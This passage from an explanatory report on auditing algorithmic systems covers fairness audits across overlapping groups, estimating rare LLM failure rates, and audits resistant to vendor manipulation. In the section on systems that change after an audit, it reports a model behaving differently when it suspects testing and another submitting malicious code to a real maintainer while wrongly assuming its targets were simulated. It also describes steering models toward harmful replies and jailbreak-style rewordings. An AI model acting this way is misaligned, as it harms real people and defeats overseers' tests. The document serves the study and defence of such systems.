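The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap. A sample that happens to understate the selection rate of Black women will probably understate the rate of Black women over 40 as well, so the two tests are not separate opportunities for error. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take account of this with the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much results vary by repeatedly resampling the data. For a lower limit on every group's disparity, the procedure is roughly as follows:

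1. The auditor calculates each group's disparity, such as the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate.
2. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some applicants appear several times and others not at all.
3. The auditor recalculates every disparity, scales each change to allow for the size of the group, and records the largest increase.
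4. After several hundred repetitions, the auditor finds the value that 95% of these largest increases do not exceed.
5. That value, scaled back to the size of each group, gives the margin to subtract from the group's original disparity.

The margins allow for the largest error in any group, so in large samples all the limits hold at once 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore look at whichever group interests them without invalidating the result. Groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample, get much wider margins.

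Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a group's disparity is within a limit from flagging a group whose disparity exceeds it. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, because it means declaring a harmful system safe. They therefore limit the chance of even one false certificate, but use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flags. This division is sensible if a flag only leads to further investigation, but less so if it leads directly to a fine.

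An audit of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, applied the method to records of 6,781 people. It looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. A false positive was someone whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years. Earlier work had found a high rate among Black defendants. The new audit traced that disparity to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone would have missed the high rates among young defendants of other races.

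The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, limits that should all have held at once 90% of the time did so 81% of the time with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. Of the groups that met a performance standard, the method could confirm only 27% with 200 cases, compared with 74% with 1,600.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a faster way to certify and flag groups without resampling. No such method can reveal much about a group with two members, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes reporting confidence intervals to show how uncertain the results for tiny groups are.

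### Choosing queries across several groups

Active auditing, which selects the most informative queries, can also compare more than two groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for estimating the largest gap between any two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the vendor reports only how the decisions differ between each pair of people. With four groups, one query yields six comparisons. The auditor starts with a set of candidate patterns of treatment, sends a query only if the remaining candidates imply different answers, and discards those that the answer contradicts.

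In tests with two groups in the COMPAS data and four in a German credit dataset, Ajarra and Basu's method usually had a much smaller error than direct sampling after 1,000 queries. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes reduced the error further, almost to zero, when the true model was among the auditor's candidates. Both methods need suitable candidate models, but random sampling does not.

They argue that reporting only differences protects the vendor's model from copying. For yes-or-no decisions, this protection is partial. If the vendor reports that the screener favoured the applicant from group A over the one from group B, the auditor knows that it recommended the first and rejected the second. The decisions stay hidden only when both applicants get the same one, which happens in half of all random pairs at selection rates of 50% and 40%.

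The method also requires groups that do not overlap, so it cannot compare Black applicants with Black women in the same audit. An auditor could divide applicants into the 1,024 groups that specify all ten attributes, but each query would then need a person from every group and would return 523,776 pairwise comparisons. Active auditing can save queries when there are only a few separate groups, but a large random sample with Cherian and Candès's margins is more practical for thousands of overlapping ones.

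## What testing can say about rare failures

Small groups are hard to audit because few of their members turn up in a random sample. Rare failures are even harder to audit for the same reason. About 390 applicants per group are enough to detect the screener's 10-point gap. But if a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one of every million replies, an auditor who reads 1,000 random replies has a 99.9% chance of seeing no such advice.

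A failure this rare still matters if enough people use the system. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million messages would mean over 2,500 failures a day.

### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor sends n random queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time, so

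(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, a service could still fail up to 3 million times daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. If one of those tests failed, the limit would rise to about 1.6 in a million.

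A model can pass every run of a test and still have a failure rate above zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate could have been as high as 0.11%. They also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a security flaw when writing code that compares secret tokens. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed in 2,000 runs each, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

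Measuring a failure rate takes even more data than putting a limit on it. To estimate a rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, the auditor needs to see about 100 failures. If one reply in a million fails, that takes about 100 million replies.

Testing also requires a way to recognise failures. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. If one reply in a million is a real failure, then among 3 million replies the judge would flag about 3,000 harmless ones and about 3 real failures. Missed failures are worse than false alarms because the auditor gets no warning. If the judge misses half of all failures, flagging none in n tests shows only that the true rate is below 6/n.

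### A target of one failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be at most 10^−9. This limit allows an average of one failure per 10^10 hours. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure would be 1,141,550 years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

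Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found one exception. If a system makes K decisions per hour during a mission of t hours, each test takes time R, and the permitted probability of failure is P, the expected testing time is approximately

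R × K × t / P.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that makes 10 decisions a second has to be tested for 1.14 million years, a system that makes one decision a day for 1.3 years, and a system that makes one a month for 16 days. Butler and Finelli did not expect a lower decision rate to help much, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and the tester also has to check every answer.

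Some decision algorithms can be tested much faster than they are used, which is harder to do with aircraft software. Suppose a screening algorithm handles 1,000 applications a day but needs only a tenth of a second for each. An auditor could run 3 million applications through it in three and a half days. If the screener never failed, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 days of use.

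The computation is easy, but obtaining enough test applications may not be. The employer would take over eight years to receive 3 million of them, and resubmitting old ones adds no information if the screener always gives the same answer to the same application. Testing invented applications would put a limit on the failure rate only for applications like them. Software must also be able to recognise the failure, such as a crash or a recommendation that changes when only the name does. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot with billions of messages a day, because nobody could replay years of its use in a few days.

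### Forecasting the worst query

An auditor who can't run enough tests to see a failure may still be able to measure how close the system comes to one. A chatbot that nearly always refuses a harmful request may comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. The procedure is as follows:

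1. The auditor draws a random set of queries, say 1,000, from the kind that the model will receive.
2. For each query, the auditor measures the elicitation probability p.
3. The auditor converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, and the conversion makes tiny probabilities easier to compare. A p of 10^−6 gives −2.63, a p of 10^−4 gives −2.22, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.37.
4. The auditor takes the ten highest scores and estimates S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the second, and so on. The auditor then fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points.
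5. To forecast the worst of n queries, the auditor sets S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converts this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution resembles one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is approximately a straight line at high scores.

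Suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.41 to the highest score. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. The auditor can therefore predict that somebody will eventually find a query that produces a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, even if the auditor has never seen one.

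Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using automatically generated requests for hazardous information on 19 topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that this rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

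The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

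Even if the worst query is unlikely to elicit a harmful reply, many queries together can carry a high risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 10^−5 probability of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test queries.

In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from its token probabilities without generating any replies. This method is quick, but it ignores all other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed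 more than half the time.

An auditor with black-box access could use this second approach, but collecting 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries would require 100,000 replies. And a query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts would almost always show a rate of zero after 100 attempts. The line can be fitted only if at least ten of the test queries produce the behaviour often enough to measure.

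### When the test misses a kind of query

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when people adapt their attacks to the model or start using it in new ways. They also tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

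Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the fitted line too steep, so the forecast is usually too high when the tail is straight. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low.

A much more dangerous error occurs when the test contains none of a rare, risky kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that gets around the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 10% chance of including one, but a billion deployment queries would include about 100,000. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast could be far too low. A better formula would not fix this, because the test data contain no information about the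 trick.

Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates in practice too. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

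Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. Only someone who can train the model can do this, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. An outside auditor would do better to sample each known kind of attack separately, as with small groups of applicants, though this would still miss attacks that nobody has thought of.

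### Making failures common on purpose

An auditor can estimate how often a rare failure occurs by sampling from a version of the model that fails often, then correcting for the difference between the two versions. This is called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmful replies.

One reply per query is not enough to reveal rare failures. Researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

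To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. If q(x) is the chance that this unsafe version produces reply x, and p(x) is the chance that the original does, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those replies. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/2,000, so the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably contain none.

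In their tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. The estimates also showed how much the wording of a request matters. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million, but the most effective of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 28%. Finding no harmful replies to one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

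Importance sampling works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally fails in a way that the unsafe version hardly ever does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues created this situation by broadening the definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. Under the broadest definition, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low.

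Other methods compare the model with a less safe version of it. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so extending the line gives an estimate of the original's rate. They used this method to identify which prompts would make the original comply at least once in 100,000 attempts, and needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. But the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold for other models or behaviours.

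Reichherzer and colleagues instead compare a model before and after safety training. They reverse the effect of the training and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common, then extrapolate back to estimate the rare failure rate from a single batch of about 1,000 runs. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to about 10^−5.

Schwarzer and Niekum object that such methods involve deliberately causing many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The risk is small for a chatbot that only produces text in a laboratory, but it would be more serious for an AI agent that can send emails or change files. Extrapolating from near misses may be safer for such an agent.

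### Methods from physics

Physicists have long had to simulate events that almost never happen, such as a molecule crossing an energy barrier. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted one of the physicists' methods to a very small language model trained on children's stories. The rare failure was a story that was very hard to read. The researchers cut a finished story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new version using a rule that favoured harder texts. They repeated this many times, gradually strengthening the preference for difficulty, and then corrected for that preference statistically to recover the original probabilities.

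*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used 8 million generated texts to study outcomes with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, according to its lay summary. Ordinary sampling would need about a hundred trillion texts to find even one such outcome. Doubling the length of the runs still changed the most extreme estimates substantially, so they are probably reliable only to the nearest order of magnitude.

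The method depends on a measure that changes gradually. A readability score shows whether a new ending brings the search closer to its target, but a judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" gives no such guidance until the model fails. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a graded substitute for such cases, and the results will depend on how well it tracks the real failure.

Liu and colleagues borrowed another method from physical simulation. The auditor keeps many unfinished replies at once, with weights that add up to 1. At regular intervals, the auditor groups the replies by how likely they seem to end in failure and adjusts each group to the same number of replies. A reply that seems likely to fail might be replaced by ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, while some that seem unlikely to fail are dropped and their weight is transferred to similar replies that remain.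 The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the replies that end in failure, and it is correct on average however the auditor forms the groups.

Grouping inputs before sampling saves work only if the groups are good. In one test, a small model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of continuing a story in a toxic way. When Liu and colleagues initially grouped the unfinished stories by the model's internal activations, they needed as few as half the samples that ordinary sampling required. When they grouped the stories only by how toxic the text was so far, they needed 2.6 times as many as ordinary sampling, because a story's first few words seldom show how it will end.

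Some estimators also make a system look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, at rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Another method, which recombines the model's internal activations, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but they argue that the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous product might reasonably prefer an overestimate.

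### What each method requires

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does black-box access suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Random queries and a way to recognise failures | Yes |
| Forecasting the worst query (Jones and colleagues) | Output probabilities, or many replies to each query | Yes, but at high cost |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's parameters | No |
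| Extrapolating from a less safe version (Pernice and Aranguri; Reichherzer and colleagues) | Two versions of the model, with next-token scores or probabilities for both | No |
| Rewriting endings (Dorman and colleagues) | A graded measure of failure, and a model that will continue a given text | Yes |
| Copying promising replies (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations, for the efficient version | Only for a less efficient version |
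| Simulating activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | No |

Goyal, Cen and Ho found that extra queries usually helped an auditor measure a gap in selection rates more than deeper access did. Access becomes relatively more useful when failures are rare. An auditor who can only count failures needs 3 million replies without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million fails, and a vendor can make that impossible by limiting queries. Access to parameters or token probabilities can reduce the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 or more, though researchers have demonstrated this mostly on small open models and for failures they had defined in advance.

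## When the system changes after the audit

A selection rate or failure rate describes the system that the auditor tested. If the vendor replaces the screener a month later, the auditor can compare the new version's answers with the old ones only on the applications in the audit set. If the new version rejects an audited applicant whom the old version recommended, the auditor knows that the screener has changed. The new version can answer differently on any other application without contradicting the audit.

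### Ordinary updates and deliberate changes

Companies usually change their models for ordinary reasons. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* describes a business whose data outgrow a simple model and a model that stops working when markets become volatile. A company might also replace a neural network with a simpler model that is cheaper to run. A thorough audit can take several months, so the vendor may have updated the screener before the report appears.

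Outsiders often cannot tell why a system changed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on the platform.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of deliberate change. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

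An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to. If it suspects that it is being tested, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Such suspicion weakens good behaviour as evidence more than bad behaviour. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned in simulated reruns,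 without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend treating undesired behaviour in a test as important evidence even when a model reasons this way.

### Manipulation-proof auditing

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an audit can guarantee if the company may change its model afterwards. They assume that the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses, such as a linear formula, and that the company has to stand by the answers it gave. Let H be the class of models the company could use, h* the audited model and S the audit set. The models that are consistent with the audit are then

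H(h*, S) = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}.

An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate of the demographic parity gap is off by at most ε for every model in this set. The company can then switch to any of those models, and the estimate will still be within ε of the true gap.

Suppose the auditor knows that the screener recommends everyone whose test score, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, reaches some cut-off. The auditor can find the cut-off in 10 queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Only one cut-off then fits the answers, so the company cannot move it without contradicting an earlier answer.

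A random sample can give an accurate estimate without providing this guarantee. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, group A has 800 applicants and the screener always rejects group B. The auditor tests 400 people from group A at random and finds that the screener recommends 200 of them. The estimate of 50% is probably accurate to within a few points. But if the company can use any model, it can change its answers for the other 400 people, and group A's rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

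### How far the gap could rise

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room an audit of limited size leaves for later changes. Their Theorem 1 concerns a fixed pool of people in two groups and a company that can use any model consistent with the audit. The largest rise in the gap that the company could bring about is at least

(N − B) / s_max,

or zero if B is larger than N. The symbols have the following meanings:

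- N is the number of people whose answers would widen the gap if the company reversed them. It counts the rejected members of the favoured group and the recommended members of the other group.
- B is the audit budget, the largest number of people the auditor can test. (It has nothing to do with group B.)
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

Suppose 500 people apply from each group, and the screener recommends 50% of group A and 40% of group B. It rejects 250 people from group A and recommends 200 from group B, so N = 450. With a budget of 100, the possible rise is

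(450 − 100) / 500 = 0.7,

which would take the gap from 10 points to 80. For instance, the auditor might have tested 50 of the rejected applicants from group A and 50 of the recommended applicants from group B. A new model could keep those 100 answers, recommend everyone else in group A and reject everyone else in group B. The selection rates would then be 90% and 10%.

This result assumes that the auditor chooses the best possible audit set. A random sample of 100 would include only about 45 of the 450 people who matter, and would allow a rise of about 81 points. To limit the rise to 5 points, the auditor would have to test 425 of the 1,000 applicants with the best possible choice, or about 945 with random sampling.

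The size of the pool hardly affects the accuracy of a sample, but it greatly affects how far the gap can rise after the audit. An audit of 2,000 people is more than enough to detect a 10-point gap among 100,000 applicants. If the two groups are equally large, the same audit still leaves room for the gap to rise by at least 86 points afterwards.

When both groups have s members, the gap after the change can reach at least 1 − B/s, however small it was before. A screener that had recommended 50% of both groups could therefore also end up with a gap of 80 percentage points.

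The ideal audit set also represents the current screener poorly, because it contains only people whose answers the company might reverse. Verma, Manisha and Gujar therefore considered an auditor who must test equal numbers from both groups and estimate the current gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the possible rise in the example is at least 78.5 points.

These are worst-case figures. The company can choose any model, even one that treats each of the 1,000 applicants individually, and it knows exactly whom the auditor tested. It wants the largest gap it can get, although a screener that extreme would be of little use for hiring, and nobody tests new applicants afterwards. The theorem therefore limits what one audit can certify about later versions, but it doesn't predict what companies will do.

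### Why the type of model matters

Real models have less freedom to change. Verma, Manisha and Gujar searched for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that still gave the same answers as in the audit. The rise in the gap was consistently smaller than the theorem allows and shrank as the audit grew. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data about defendants, the rise was very small once the audit covered more than about 50 people. A logistic regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results, so changing a weight to affect one person also changes the scores of many others.

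A model that can fit any data has no such constraint. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no strategy for choosing queries then protects better than random sampling, so active query selection offers no advantage. One applicant's answer tells the auditor nothing about anyone else's, and only the share of each group that the auditor tests matters. If that share is 10% in both groups, the gaps consistent with the audit span a range of

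2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8,

where 2 is the whole range from a 100-point advantage for one group to a 100-point advantage for the other.

This is consistent with the ideal auditor reducing the possible rise from 81 points to 70, because that auditor guarded only against changes that favour group A. With the same 100 answers, the company could still reject all of group A and recommend all of group B, a 100-point gap in the other direction, so the full range is still 1.8.

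Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues also tried 500 configurations of four kinds of model on three datasets, with random audits of 10% of the people. On the two larger datasets, linear models left very little room for change. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely and became harder to audit. The most flexible models came close to the maximum range on the student data and on an income dataset. An auditor therefore learns more about later versions from auditing a simple formula than from auditing a large neural network, provided the company keeps using a simple formula.

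### Keeping the test inputs secret

A company that knows the test inputs can treat them differently from other inputs. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its Ad Library, a searchable archive of advertisements. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. This made the company appear compliant when regulators searched, even though it had not introduced systematic filtering.

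In a fairness audit, a few altered answers can have the same effect. With 200 people from each group, each answer changes the gap by half a point, so two altered answers can hide a disparity of one point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a procedure that hides the audit set:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large set of candidate applications.
2. The vendor runs the screener on all of them and stores the answers.
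3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection using private information retrieval. In this cryptographic method, the vendor's server processes an encrypted request and cannot learn which answers the auditor read.
4. The auditor calculates the gap. The auditor also checks a few answers against ones obtained independently, for instance by using the service as an ordinary customer.

Retrieving an answer from a database that can hold a million yes-or-no answers takes about a millisecond. The table shows the calculated chance that an auditor with 50 independently obtained answers will catch a company that hides half of its gap.

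| Data and groups compared | Company knows the audit set | Audit set is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection increases because a company that cannot see the audit set has to allow for random variation in which candidates are drawn. In these calculations, the company removed the entire gap among the candidates to improve its chance of passing. A company willing to risk failing would alter fewer answers, so secrecy would have less of an advantage. Detection was poor for the hate-speech data because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates. The candidates also have to resemble real applicants, or the company could pass the audit and still treat real applicants unfairly.

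Secrecy could also help after the audit, because the company would not know which answers it had to preserve. In the example with 500 applicants per group, raising the gap by 10 points requires changing 50 answers. If the auditor had secretly tested a random 100 of the 1,000 applicants, repeating those queries would have an over 99% chance of exposing at least one change. For a 2-point rise, which requires 10 changes, the chance would be about 65%.

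### Using knowledge the company lacks

An auditor can also check whether a system gives more wrong answers than expected. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases whose correct answers are known. If the company alters its answers to look fair, it will probably get more of these cases wrong. The auditor sets a maximum error rate, based on how well good models do at the task, and treats a higher rate as a sign of manipulation.

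The company must not know the auditor's dataset. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows the dataset can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark is a poor choice of audit dataset.

Even a secret dataset leaves some room for manipulation. If the maximum error rate is 15% and the company's real model errs in 12% of cases, it has a margin of 3 percentage points. In an audit of two groups of 1,000 people, that margin is 60 answers, enough to hide up to 6 points of the gap between them.

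Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. Companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on how strictly the auditor judged errors. In the smile-recognition task, the gap they could conceal fell to zero as the audit grew towards 5,000 cases. Good models make similar numbers of errors on that task, so the auditor can set a tight limit. In the other three experiments, companies could still conceal some of the gap however many cases the auditor used.

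The method can fail completely if the correct answers give both groups the same selection rate. In that case, making a biased model's answers look fairer brings them closer to the correct ones, so auditors can't detect the manipulation from the error rate.

The defence suits tasks such as content moderation, where an auditor can assemble clear cases independently. It is harder to use for hiring because of the oracle problem. The employer usually holds the best evidence of who did the job well, so it would know the answers that are meant to be secret.

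### Repeating the audit

A fresh random sample measures how the current system treats people, whereas repeating the old queries only checks whether the company has kept its old answers. In the worst case above, where the selection rates became 90% and 10%, a new sample of 20 people from each group would almost certainly reveal the disparity. Repeated audits therefore guard against such changes with much less testing than a single audit of nearly everyone.

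Smaller changes are harder to detect because both audits contain sampling error. If the auditor tests 1,000 people per group each time, the measured gap has to change by about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant. The auditor can detect smaller changes by running the old and new versions on the same applications, as in a paired test, but only if the vendor has kept the old one.

If a screener handles 1,000 applications a day and the auditor returns every three months, a harmful update could affect about 90,000 applications before anyone tests it. More frequent audits shorten that delay, but they produce more false alarms unless the auditor corrects for repeated testing, for example with a sequential test.

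A company that knows the date of the next audit could restore the old version in time for it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, and they call for continuous or adaptive audits. Unannounced tests, or continuous checks of real decisions, would make it harder to switch versions for an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar leave repeated audits to future work, so their bound does not show how often an auditor would need to return.

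### Deciding which updates to allow

Holding a company to its old answers can also block useful updates. If the audit set is large enough to determine the gap under Yan and Zhang's definition, it may determine almost the whole model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, a January 2026 paper by Ajarra and Basu, instead examines which new models would preserve the property the auditor measured.

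The company tells the auditor what class of models it wants to use next, and the auditor does not need to know what kind of model it uses now. The auditor then uses a sample of the current system's answers to find the members of the new class with about the same gap. Ajarra and Basu call them the prospect class:

P(F, ε) = {f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f*)| ≤ ε}.

Here F is the new class, μ(f) is the gap of model f, f* is the member of F whose gap is closest to the current system's, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the screener's gap is 10 points, the new class can match it exactly, and the tolerance is 1 point. Then any model in F with a gap of 9 to 11 points qualifies, even if its answers for people in the audit set differ from the current system's.

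A weak audit has to find only one suitable model, while a strong audit has to identify all of them, which gives the company more choice but takes more data. For weak audits, the sample size depends on how many different patterns the new class can produce in its treatment of the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the SP dimension. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many cases. If the SP dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

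They tested the theory by auditing a logistic regression that the company planned to replace with a neural network or a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data. There were too many possible replacements to check them all, so they examined a random selection. They suggest the approach for language models, which change often, but have not yet tested it on them.

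An update that preserves the gap may still change the screener in other ways. The new screener could recommend 50% of group A and 40% of group B as before, but pass over more of the qualified applicants in both groups. If the old gap was unlawful, the new one will be too. The gap can also change when different people apply, even if the model stays the same. Finally, the company has to deploy a model that the auditor approved, and cryptographic commitments could help enforce this.

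Choosing among approved models also gives the company some discretion. It could train many models and pick the one that suits it best, without editing any parameters by hand. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), even retraining the chosen model from the same code and data would not reveal this selection. The paper suggests that companies register their plans in advance, so that auditors with access to the code and data can check whether the companies followed those plans.

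## What the auditor may see, and how a company can prove which system it runs

Most of the methods described so far need only the screener's answers. Auditors who could also see its scores, parameters or the vendor's files would learn things they could not learn from any number of answers. Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs, and vendors have reasons to refuse it.

### What each kind of access reveals

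| Access | What the auditor can learn about the screener | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Selection rates, and whether a different name changes the answer | How close a rejected applicant came to the cut-off |
| Scores | Near misses, and shifts too small to change a recommendation | How the screener arrived at the score |
| Model internals | Which computations affect the score, and which inputs make the screener fail | What the vendor wanted it to predict, and why |
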